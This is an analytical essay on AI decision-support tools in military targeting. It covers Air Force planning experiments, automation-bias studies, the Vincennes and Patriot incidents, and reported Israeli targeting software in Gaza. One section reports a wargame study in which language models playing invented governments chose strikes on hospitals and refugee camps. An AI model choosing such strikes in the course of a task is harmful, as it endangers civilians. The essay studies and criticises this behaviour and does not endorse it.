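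The accounts of DASH 2 differ in tone. The official account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that the software was about as accurate as people after only two weeks of development. But Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the program, told reporters that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable," according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). He described the errors as subtle, such as choosing a sensor unsuited to the weather. A planner would immediately notice a tank assigned to an air mission, but could easily miss a sensor that can't see through cloud.

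By Claude's figures, the software is about 400 times faster per plan. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, reported a sixteenfold speed-up in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. They may have been timing different parts of the job. How long it takes to reach a decision matters more to a commander than how long it takes to generate a plan, and software can generate plans almost instantly without making decisions much faster.

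Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems, or some 300 per problem. If 70 percent of a tool's solutions are valid, as with one of the tools tested, 90 of those 300 are invalid. Nobody can check 300 solutions during a battle, so people choose from the top of a list that the software has ranked. Whether the first three or four solutions are sound therefore matters more than the average quality of all 300, but the published results don't report the top-ranked solutions separately.

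In DASH 3, evaluators judged 97 percent of the best tool's courses of action "viable and tactically valid," against 48 percent of those that people wrote, according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing documents, including tables of how well each missile and jammer works. The people did worse partly because they forgot or misremembered some of this material under pressure. "The computer does not forget," Ohlund said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). This is good evidence that software can keep track of more facts than a tired planner can, which is much of the case for using it.

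The gap between the AI's 97 percent and the humans' 48 percent is weaker evidence that AI plans twice as well as trained staff. Ohlund gave most of the reasons in the same interview. The organizers deliberately gave the battle managers unfamiliar problems involving ships, satellites and electronic warfare, when most of them had trained for air operations. One had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They also worked without the classified networks and real performance data they normally use. The company with the best tool had cleaned up the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance for its software beforehand. The comparison also sets that tool's score against the overall human result. Henley gives no scores for the other tools, though one participant described some of the AI's plans as "about 80% solutions."

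Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and drafting courses of action is only one of 13 steps toward a plan that units can carry out. Weather had caused a subtle error in DASH 2. In DASH 3, it was included only when organizers manually announced effects such as a closed airfield.

MASH tested a chain of tools in which each tool's output became the next one's input, which is closer to how an AI-DSS works. Errors can add up in a chain. If three tools are each right 95 percent of the time and none corrects another's mistakes, the final answer is right about 86 percent of the time. Ohlund reported a large gain in speed and said analysis was still under way, but DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* gives no error rate. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, on the July 2026 experiment, quotes a researcher who says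 a well-designed team of people and machines can free an operator's attention. That may well be true, but the article has no figures for the quality of the plans.

Even the best of these results measure only whether a plan could work. In DASH 2, the task began with an identified target, so a tool could score perfectly by sending the right bomb to a farm that someone had wrongly labelled a command post. DASH 3 also scored the machine's plans against people's plans. That comparison does not show whether officers who choose from the machine's plans make better decisions than officers who write their own, which a commander would want to know.

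### Language models that pick targets

A workable plan can still be unlawful. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) measured how often language models choose to attack civilians in a simulated air war among six invented countries, all played by the same model. In each of 14 turns, every country chose up to three actions from a menu of 30, which included diplomacy, cyber operations and 15 kinds of strike. Five of the strikes hit military targets, five hit "dual-use" sites such as bridges and power stations that serve both soldiers and civilians, and five hit civilian sites such as a hospital or a refugee camp. Drinkall ran the war 30 times with each of three models, varying the region.

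| Model | Runs with at least one strike on a civilian site | Average number of such strikes per run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-2.5 | About 17% | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | About 33% | 1.50 |
| LLaMA-3.1 | About 67% | 3.47 |

All three models also chose roughly 15 to 17 strikes on dual-use sites per run, which may or may not be lawful depending on the circumstances. Drinkall used past attacks to assign each kind of dual-use or civilian target an expected number of civilian deaths, such as 5 for a bridge and 210 for a hospital. The average expected deaths per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns of the war to 27.7 in the last five. A staff that keeps asking a model for new plans as a crisis develops might therefore get more dangerous advice late in the crisis than single-question tests would suggest.

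The percentages look worse than they are because each run contained up to 252 decisions (six countries taking up to three actions in each of 14 turns). A player who picked from the menu at random would hit about 42 civilian sites per run, so even LLaMA-3.1 passed up most of its opportunities to do so. Still, a military lawyer would not accept a planning officer who proposed bombing a hospital once in a few hundred decisions, and at that rate, software that drafts thousands of plans would propose it regularly.

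These results may not apply well to a real headquarters. The models played governments at war, whereas a planning tool drafts options for a staff with rules of engagement and a no-strike list. Drinkall acknowledges that the menu may have encouraged aggression because half its actions were strikes. Drinkall also did not test people in the same game, so we can't tell whether officers would have done better. The models are several generations old, and newer ones may behave quite differently.

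The differences between the models are the more lasting result. LLaMA-3.1 hit civilian sites almost four times as often as Gemini-2.5 under the same instructions, while changing the region made no clear difference to these strikes. The choice of supplier can therefore affect which targets reach a commander's screen. This matters for Maven, which has relied on Anthropic's Claude for its language-model functions. The Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in 2026 and has made agreements with other companies, as CSIS recounts. If it replaces the model, test results for the old one will not necessarily apply to the new one.

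Summaries need their own test for omissions. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, has said that language models can absorb thousands of detections and find patterns in them over time, according to CSIS. Another Maven tool works with documents that users upload. The usual worry about such tools is hallucination, in which a model invents something. The DASH 3 organizers watched for hallucinations and saw none, but a summary can leave out the patrol's doubt about the truck without inventing anything. Testers could plant a dissenting report among a hundred others and count how often it appeared in the summary.

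### Faster and better

The evidence that AI speeds up targeting is strong. CSIS reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what was possible before Maven. An intelligence official told Manson that language models had increased the speed another fivefold. GZERO Media (2026), also drawing on Manson, reports an increase from about 1,000 targets a day before language models to 5,000 with them.

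The case that decisions have improved depends more on argument. Cukor, Maven's first director, said that analysts used to spend about 97 percent of their time gathering data and only 3 percent analyzing it. If software gathers the data, they could examine each target much more thoroughly. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality," because people can check the AI's labels in the same program. This reasoning shows only that people have the opportunity to check. To show that quality has held up, the military would need to publish how many targets the software identified correctly, and how many civilians died per strike with and without Maven.

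GZERO Media reports that Manson, like the critics at the September hearing, worries that people are losing the ability to cross-check targets at this pace. Higher volume makes this more serious. If 2 percent of targets are wrong, a force that processes 1,000 a day makes 20 mistakes, and one that processes 5,000 makes 100. The larger force would have to cut its error rate to 0.4 percent to make only 20.

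## Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

A wrong entry on a target list leads to a wrong strike only if everyone who could reject it lets it through. Officials who promise to keep a human in the loop are counting on someone to notice the error. Psychologists studied how well people supervise machines long before the current wave of AI, often with pilots and doctors. They describe people failing in two opposite ways, by trusting the machine too much or too little.

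Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. It produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when an analyst approves a strike on a tractor that the software has labeled a launcher. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm, as when the software doesn't mark the clinic next door and the analyst never looks for one. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) point out in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that in severe cases people side with the system even against evidence in front of them. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject an automated system's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. For example, an officer might ignore a correct warning about a school because last week's was false.

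Automation bias can occur even when people are not rushed. Kahn and colleagues cite the British Post Office, whose faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. Managers found it easier to believe that hundreds of branch operators were thieves than that the software was wrong. According to Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, such software relieves people of mental work but also encourages them to hand over their judgment. The same quality that makes it useful may therefore contribute to automation bias.

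### Two experiments with an AI adviser

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether aircraft in pictures belonged to a friendly or an enemy military. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer.

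In each round, the person answered first. In most rounds, they then saw a recommendation that the researchers attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomized whether its advice was right or wrong. The person could then keep or change their first answer.

People changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. After AI advice, the rate depended on their background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured with questions about knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least background, 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those with the most. The researchers conclude that novices distrust AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot rely on it about as much as they should.

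The curve is real but modest, and it rests on a weak measure of automation bias because the measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Another result supports the conclusion better. Among people who had done badly in practice, those with more background in AI made better use of its advice, with accuracy rising from about 50 percent to nearly 70. The average practice score was 2.65 out of 5 on a question with two possible answers, which is hardly better than guessing, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice.

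Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure automation bias directly, they counted how often people switched from their own answer to follow wrong advice from the AI in the easier rounds, where they could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

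| | Public | Cadets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all these rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong advice, as an estimated share of rounds with wrong advice | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Average score in practice | 52% | 77% |

The third row is the more useful measure of error, because people can follow wrong advice only in rounds where the advice is wrong. The margins of error are wide (15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public, 4.4 to 12.1 percent for the cadets) but do not overlap.

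These rates understate how often wrong advice led people to give up a right answer, because they include people whose first answer was already wrong and so matched the advice. If between half and three quarters of the public's first answers were right, then people who started with the right answer gave it up roughly a quarter to a third of the time. For cadets, the figure would be about one in ten.

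This is good news for armed forces, though the reason is uncertain. The cadets knew more about AI and were much better at the task, but the difference remains after controlling for both. They also took the test three years later, after chatbots had become common, and fewer than half of those invited took part. Kahn and colleagues think that military education helped but acknowledge that their data cannot prove it.

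They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias, but that figure is probably misleading. For the public, it comes from 718 "rejections" in 1,592 rounds, which seem to be all of the public's easier rounds with AI advice. The advice would have been correct in only about half of those rounds, so the public would have "rejected" it in nine in ten of the rounds where it was correct. Many of these "rejections" must come from people who were already right and had no reason to change their answer.

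The task resembles one small part of targeting, in which an analyst looks at a picture and accepts or rejects a label. It leaves out the fatigue, the superior officer waiting for an answer and the consequences. The experiment also could not detect errors of omission. The largest difference is probably that the advice was wrong half the time, while military software should be right far more often. That higher accuracy could make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with erratic ones.

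The researchers left the harder rounds out of this analysis. Those rounds completely hid one of the identifying features, so nobody could check the advice by looking. An officer who sees only a label and a confidence score is in much the same position.

### USS *Vincennes*, 1988

On July 3, 1988, the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf. All 290 people aboard died, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The ship's AEGIS system tracked aircraft by radar and guided missiles against them. The crew was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airfield that Iran's military also used. The captain decided to fire seven minutes and five seconds after the first radar contact, and had less than one minute to make that decision.

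The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony. It found that an operator had picked up a military identification signal and announced an F-14 fighter. The signal may have come from another plane, on the ground, because the operator had pointed the equipment at the airfield and it did not follow the airliner automatically. Later a sailor repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending toward the ship, though his own display would have shown it climbing. The captain's chief adviser on air defense had a display that would have shown the same thing, but passed the report on without looking. The adviser said of the sailors, "I had no reason to doubt them."

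Medical experts on the investigation suggested that once the sailor was sure he was tracking an F-14, his mind rejected data that didn't fit. Senior commanders disagreed about how much this mattered. General George Crist, who led US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it because the aircraft was close, unidentified and not answering the radio.

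Kahn and her colleagues write in both of their papers that AEGIS correctly identified a civilian aircraft, and in the West Point paper they treat the case as an example of algorithm aversion. Crowe contradicts this, writing that the sensor data were accurate but that AEGIS was never meant to identify types of aircraft, a decision he called "still a matter for human judgment." So the machine gave the crew no correct identification to reject. They misread largely correct data, and the people who could have checked the data relied on each other.

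The case therefore offers little evidence about how people treat a recommendation from today's software. The main screen could not show altitude in real time, so a modern AI-DSS might have helped by displaying "climbing" next to the aircraft. But it might also have scored the aircraft as a threat, because the flight was 27 minutes later than any scheduled departure and three or four miles off the center of its air corridor. The case shows more clearly that correct data on a screen doesn't help if nobody reads it, which is a particular risk when the crew has already made up its mind.

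### Patriot, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defense system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The two aircraft made up 18 percent of the 11 targets that US Patriot units fired on in the war, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007). Hawley, an Army psychologist, had led the study of what went wrong with the crews.

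Part of the explanation is the same base-rate problem that makes a good detector raise mostly false alarms over farmland. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, compared 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft with nine engagements of enemy missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to 1. With about 60 Patriot units in the field, the system could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare misclassification was likely to happen eventually.

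Patriot crews were poorly prepared to catch the system's mistakes. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but Hawley found that the crews' training never covered this. They practiced routine drills in a culture that prized "trusting the system without question." Their officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and lost some of the skills needed to keep track of everything else in the air, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Kahn and colleagues note in their 2024 paper that in some of the 2003 incidents, the system was in a mode that required a person to approve the shot, and the person approved it.

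A misunderstood order led to the loss of the F/A-18. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they put the launchers on standby. Then radar interference produced a false missile track. According to Hawley (2017) in *Patriot Wars*, the officer in charge at battalion level ordered the launchers brought to "ready," intending only to prepare them. But the batteries below him were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and hit the jet instead.

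Patriot is a poor guide to how often analysts using Maven miss errors. In automatic mode it is closer to an autonomous weapon than to an AI-DSS, and its software followed fixed rules rather than learning from data. Its crews had seconds or minutes, whereas staff planning a strike usually have hours. Patriot is better evidence of an organizational problem that can occur with any kind of software. The Army had test results showing how the software failed, but the people at the consoles did not have them.

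### What a review can catch

Two invented examples show how much depends on the reviewer's time and evidence. The first is about time. The average time to review a recommendation is the number of reviewers multiplied by the time each has, divided by the number of recommendations.

Suppose ten reviewers, each working eight hours, share 1,000 recommendations. They have 4,800 minutes in all, or 4.8 minutes per recommendation. If faster software produces 5,000 recommendations and the staff stays the same, they have 58 seconds for each one. If two people must also review each recommendation separately, each person has 29 seconds to do so.

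An average review time limits the total amount of checking, though it doesn't show how reviewers divide their time between targets. Critics of Israel's campaign in Gaza have paid so much attention to reported review times because of that limit.

For a second illustrative calculation, suppose that 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and that neither of two reviewers rejects a correct one. The first reviewer has evidence that the software did not use and catches 80 of the errors, while the second rereads the source that misled the software and catches 10.

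| | Errors caught | Errors let through | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No review | 0 | 100 | 10% |
| Rereading the same source | 10 | 90 | 9.1% |
| Independent evidence | 80 | 20 | 2.2% |

Both reviewers formally have the same job, and either would satisfy a rule that a human must approve every target, but the second barely improves the list. More time would not help that reviewer much, because rereading the source does not correct its errors.

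Suppose better software gets only 10 of the 1,000 recommendations wrong. Suppose also that the first reviewer, who now sees an error once in a hundred cases, becomes less alert and catches 40 percent of errors instead of 80. Six errors get through instead of 20, so the list improves even though the reviewer gets worse. If the number of recommendations then rises fivefold, 30 errors get through, which is more than the original 20.

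### Showing confidence and sources

An AI-DSS can show a confidence score and the provenance of its evidence next to each recommendation. The two experiments offer some indirect evidence on how confidence scores might affect users. Cadets changed their answer nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the comparable public sample hardly reacted to the description. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that the cadets' trust was well calibrated. It is generally sensible to give more weight to a system that has passed tests, but the "tested" adviser in this experiment was wrong as often as the other one. The label made cadets more willing to change their answers without making the advice better. A confidence score that nobody has checked against real results could likewise make an officer more willing to follow a recommendation that is no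 more likely to be right.

AI explanations have a mixed record in medicine. Clinicians were less accurate with a biased diagnostic AI than without it, and were still 9.1 percentage points less accurate when the AI explained its answers. In another study, trainee doctors' accuracy in reading heart traces fell from 57 to 48 percent when they used a tool that researchers had manipulated. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI.

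Showing people too much information can keep them from seeing what is wrong. In 2009, ice on an Air France jet over the Atlantic disrupted its speed readings, and the autopilot shut off. The pilots then faced so many alerts that they failed to recognize that the plane was stalling, and it crashed.

Provenance, unlike an explanation, can lead the reviewer to the original photograph or report. Neither experiment tested provenance. It should help reviewers notice stale evidence or a single report that appears twice. It can't help a reviewer who has no time to open the files, or whose only source is the one that caused the software's error.

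### Judging first and checking independently

Another remedy is to have analysts judge a picture before they see the software's label, so that the label can't sway them. People in both experiments did this in every round, and the researchers in the West Point study even reminded them of their first answer. Some still switched from a correct answer to a wrong one. The experiments can't show whether judging first helps at all, because no group saw the advice first. Judging first also gives up much of the time the software saves. A force could limit the delay by doing it only for a random sample of targets, which would also show how often analysts and software disagree.

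The evidence for independent verification is stronger. Romeo and Conti's review found that the most effective designs prompt people to question the output and verify it for themselves. On the *Vincennes*, another display would have contradicted the report that the aircraft was descending. For a planned strike, verification might mean a new drone flight, a call to someone who knows the area, or a search of civilian maps that the software did not use. The law of war has its own requirements for verifying targets, but the practical reason to verify them is that no other step in calculation 2 removes most of the errors.

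Human approval can be slow. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force allowed Patriot units to fire only with its specific permission. They shot down no more friendly aircraft in that war, but they didn't fire at anything else either. Hawley writes that the rule effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives before a unit can get permission. No more missiles came, so nobody learned what harm the restriction might have done.

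### Training on known failures

After 2003 the Army began training Patriot crews on incidents like the two shootdowns and teaching them how to question the system's classifications. The Defense Science Board had called for exercises with "unbriefed surprises," problems that crews do not know are coming. The new training addressed the worst gap in the earlier training, but the results were limited. Hawley reported in 2017 that the same kind of mistake still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script. The Army had not made the training much longer, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became truly proficient.

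If people with a little knowledge of AI follow its advice most readily, as the curve in Horowitz and Kahn suggests, a one-hour briefing might increase trust without improving skill. This is only a possibility, since the researchers compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, recommend practical guidance and training to keep the quality of human judgment high. The Patriot record suggests that such training has to cover the particular system's failures and include plenty of practice at spotting them.

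Software updates can make training obsolete. Boeing did not adequately tell pilots about a change to its flight-control software. Kahn and colleagues report that US accident investigators later examined three flights on which the software activated when it should not have, and found that the pilots had not responded as Boeing had assumed. Likewise, an analyst who has learned that a detector confuses tractors with launchers may be unprepared for the next version's mistakes.

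Automation has made flying much safer, but it also gives pilots less practice at handling difficult situations by hand. Similarly, analysts who mostly approve boxes that software draws on images may lose some of their ability to read an image on their own, which they need to notice when a box is wrong.

### Second reviewers and limits on pace

A second reviewer, like a second sensor, helps only if the two do not make the same mistakes. If each independently catches 80 percent of errors, only four out of 100 get through. If both reread the same faulty source and are fooled by the same things, the second may catch nothing the first missed, and 20 get through.

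On the *Vincennes*, three other crew members supported the belief that the aircraft was descending, but investigators could not tell whether they had reached it independently. Crist also thought that a change of assignments that put an inexperienced officer in a key position had removed a double check. The "second look" before the F/A-18 shootdown failed because the officer who gave the order and the battery crews who received it understood "ready" differently. Second reviewers therefore need to see the evidence before they hear the first reviewer's opinion, and their approval has to be a separate act that cannot launch anything by accident.

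A reviewer's chance of catching a machine's mistake depends in large part on how the system was designed. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a force puts a system into use, and calls for certification before the government awards a contract. Patriot's automatic mode supports that argument, because it gave operators few chances to intervene. But the Army changed the crews' training and the chain of approval two decades after it introduced Patriot, so some problems can be fixed later.

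Commanders can limit the pace of decisions at any time, but the evidence that this would help is mostly indirect. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. However, more of the aircraft was also hidden in those rounds, so time pressure may not be the cause. Neither experiment tested a cap on the number of decisions.

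Calculation 1 at least gives a way to work out a cap. If a proper check takes 30 minutes, ten reviewers working eight hours can check 160 targets a day. A commander who wants to approve 1,000 a day would need 63 reviewers, or would have to decide which targets can safely be checked less thoroughly.

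## What did human approval amount to in Gaza?

After the Hamas-led attack of October 7, 2023, which killed about 1,200 people in Israel, the Israeli military struck some 15,000 targets in Gaza in 35 days. In the 51-day war of 2014 it struck at most 6,231, according to *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a November 2023 investigation by +972 Magazine. In earlier operations, the air force struck 100 to 200 targets a day and ran out of ones with military value. This time it had software that helped it find more. Some officers who used the software say they approved targets in seconds, while the military says trained analysts examined every one.

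### The Gospel, Lavender and "Where's Daddy?"

The Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other structures as targets. *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (Israel Defense Forces [IDF], 2024) describes it as a tool that combines data from separate databases and suggests objects that may have a link to an armed group. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that a targeting center built on AI produced 100 new targets a day in the 2021 fighting, whereas staff had at times found 50 a year. The IDF says that an analyst must examine each suggestion and its supporting evidence, and an authorized intelligence officer must then approve it. A former intelligence officer told +972 Magazine that a person looked at each target before an attack but didn't need to spend much time on it.

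According to officers who used it, the Lavender software draws on mass surveillance to rate almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, uses positive-unlabeled learning. In this method, developers give the software data about people they already consider militants, along with unlabeled data about everyone else. The software finds what the first group has in common and scores other people by their resemblance to it.

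A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, the head of Israel's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, describes a similar machine. Its warning signs include being in a chat group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses. Civilians also change phones and addresses often when their city is being bombed. Officers choose the score above which a person becomes a potential target. The officers said the human step that followed was to check that the person was a man.

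The "Where's Daddy?" tool tracks the phones of people already on a list and alerts a targeting officer when one of those people enters a particular place, often the family home. The officer can then mark the house for bombing. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function, but could not confirm how it works. It also warned that phones are an unreliable way to locate people, since people in a war zone often change devices and numbers.

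### What six officers reported

Most of what is publicly known about Lavender comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. Yuval Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to find targets during the war. Four of them said Lavender had at one point marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants, most of them junior.

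In previous wars, the military had bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. Staff gathered evidence on each one, and a legal adviser signed off, according to The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024), which reported the same testimonies. After October 7, the military made every member of Hamas's military wing a potential target, regardless of rank. Staff could not investigate tens of thousands of people in the old way. They checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and judged 90 percent correct. About two weeks into the war, after this check, commanders allowed officers to act on the list without examining the raw intelligence or the reasons for a rating.

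One officer, whom Abraham calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day, and had "zero added value as a human." At 20 seconds each, one person could approve all 37,000 names in 26 eight-hour days. B. listened for a male voice, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. This check would catch a phone that a militant had given to his wife, but not one given to his brother or son, which B. said was the most common kind of mistake.

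The IDF disputes most of this. Its replies below come from a statement it sent to the Guardian in April 2024 and from its longer account, last updated in October 2026.

| Subject | The officers' account | The military's reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What Lavender is | A system that rates people and marked up to 37,000 as suspected militants | A database for cross-referencing intelligence, and not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces may attack |
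| Accuracy | About 10% of those marked were not in the military wings | Staff regularly update the database and verify its data; no error rate given |
| Human check | About 20 seconds, to confirm that the target was a man | An analyst independently examines each target, an intelligence officer approves it and a commander decides on the strike |
| Accepted civilian deaths | Up to 15 or 20 for a junior militant, and more than 100 for some commanders | Commanders weigh harm against military advantage for each strike, never by category |
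| Strikes on homes | The preferred method, because homes were easier to find | "Outright rejects" any policy of killing tens of thousands of people at home |
| Weapons | Unguided bombs for junior militants | Unguided bombs are standard and aircraft release them precisely; most munitions used were guided |

Much of the military's reply describes what its procedures require, while the officers describe what they did. Both accounts could be accurate if officers skipped the required examination under pressure to produce targets. The reply that Lavender is not a list of confirmed operatives does not address the officers' complaint that the military bombed people nobody had confirmed as operatives. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) adds that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

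The military told the Guardian that it uses no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist." But in a February 2023 presentation, the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200 described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists," first used in Gaza in 2021. Abraham obtained the slides, which show software rating people by their similarity to known militants. The speaker stressed that people make the final decisions. Human Rights Watch can't be certain that this tool was Lavender, but the talk shows that the military had software of the kind it now denies using.

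### How much the 10 percent figure can tell

According to a commentary for West Point's Lieber Institute, a 10 percent error rate over 37,000 names could mean thousands of misidentified civilians. Multiplying the two gives 3,700, but both the error rate and the number of names are uncertain. The 37,000 figure comes from the longest list, which counted people marked, not people killed.

The error rate also depended on the threshold. On days when too few people scored high enough, officers lowered it. B. said that when the military defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the machine began to flag police officers and civil defense workers. A sample that was 90 percent correct at one threshold is weak evidence of accuracy among the names added at a lower one.

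What counted as "correct" is also unclear. A source who had worked with Lavender's data scientists said the scientists had included civil defense workers among the "Hamas operatives" in the training data. If the staff who checked the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correctly identified operatives.

The size of the list is another reason for doubt. American and Israeli estimates before the war put Hamas's military wing at 25,000 to 30,000 people, according to the Guardian. If 90 percent of the 37,000 people on the list had been militants, it would have included 33,300 militants. Fighters from Islamic Jihad could account for the difference, but only if Lavender had identified most members of both groups, including junior ones whom Israel had not routinely tracked, according to B. A broad definition of membership seems a likelier explanation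 for at least part of the list.

### Evidence since the investigation

The claim about accepted civilian deaths has the most support. In December 2024, the New York Times published an investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, over 25 of whom had helped select or vet targets, according to Country News. It found that immediately after the October 7 attack, the military let mid-ranking officers order strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk, according to Nukta, citing Reuters. The military acknowledged changing its rules of engagement but said it had followed the law. The newspaper also used data from the monitoring group Airwars, which included 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people, according to Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*.

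*'NAZA'* (Abraham and Szor, 2026), a documentary presented in September 2026, is based on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. The title is the Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage. One officer described hundreds of cases in which he knew a family was at home, with the television on or a baby crying, and cleared the bombing anyway. Abraham and Szor conclude that the killing of civilians was intentional, and say that in many cases the targeted man turned out not to be there. The film adds witnesses, but they overlap with the sources for Abraham's earlier reports, which included some of the same testimony.

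The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* objects that estimating civilian deaths before a strike does not prove an intention to cause them, since an armed force must make such estimates to limit harm. It also notes that B. himself described permission to bomb as "subject to an examination of collateral damage." This fairly corrects the impression that a bomb directly followed a 20-second check. But as the article accepts, the dispute is then over how high the limits were and how reliable the estimates were. On reliability, the New York Times reported that the military had used a "crude statistical model," and B. said that in the first week officers couldn't really tell who was at home.

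Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, calls the campaign a genocide and argues that we can learn almost nothing about the total killed from the fact that a human signed off on each strike. By February 2026, Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths, and Israeli military officials had reportedly accepted a figure of about 70,000. Daniel's claim that AI made killing on this scale possible is most convincing for junior militants, because staff could not have investigated them one by one. It is weaker for the high-rises and public buildings that the military called "power targets," because an air force has little need for AI to find them. These buildings made up half of the targets in the first five days.

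Ben Daniel also recounts an exchange suggesting that some of the pressure came from Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. About 48 hours into the war, the chief of staff told the cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000, and the chief of staff answered that the army did not have that many approved targets.

### Wrong names, shallow checks and permissive rules

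Civilians could have died in these strikes because the software marked the wrong person, or because a reviewer with 20 seconds and little evidence missed the mistake. Even when both were right about the target, civilians could have died because the rules allowed officers to kill his family and neighbors along with him.

According to +972 Magazine's sources, the file on each target includes an estimate of how many civilians an attack would kill. When commanders issued the directive "Collateral Damage 5," officers could strike every target whose file showed five or fewer. Before the war, one source said, a strike on a house with that number would not always have been approved unless a senior commander lived there. The officer's judgment about civilians thus consisted of comparing an estimate with a limit that someone else had set.

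An invented example shows how much the limit on civilian deaths can matter. Suppose software proposes 1,000 men for attack at home, and 100 of them are not militants. In 400 of the houses, the man is with four civilians, and in the other 600 he is with fourteen. The errors are spread evenly across the houses, and each bomb kills everyone inside. The rules allow up to 15 civilian deaths per target.

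| Change | Houses bombed | Civilians killed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,000 | 10,100 |
| A careful review removes 80 of the 100 wrong names | 920 | 9,220 |
| Perfect software removes all 100 | 900 | 9,000 |
| The limit falls from 15 to 5, with the same errors | 400 | 1,640 |

Perfect identification saves 11 percent of the civilians, compared with 84 percent for the lower limit. If the perfect software also found 100 real militants to replace the wrong names, deaths would return to about 10,000. A longer review would not help either, because an officer who spent an hour on each house would confirm that the militant lived there with fourteen relatives, and the rules would still allow the strike.

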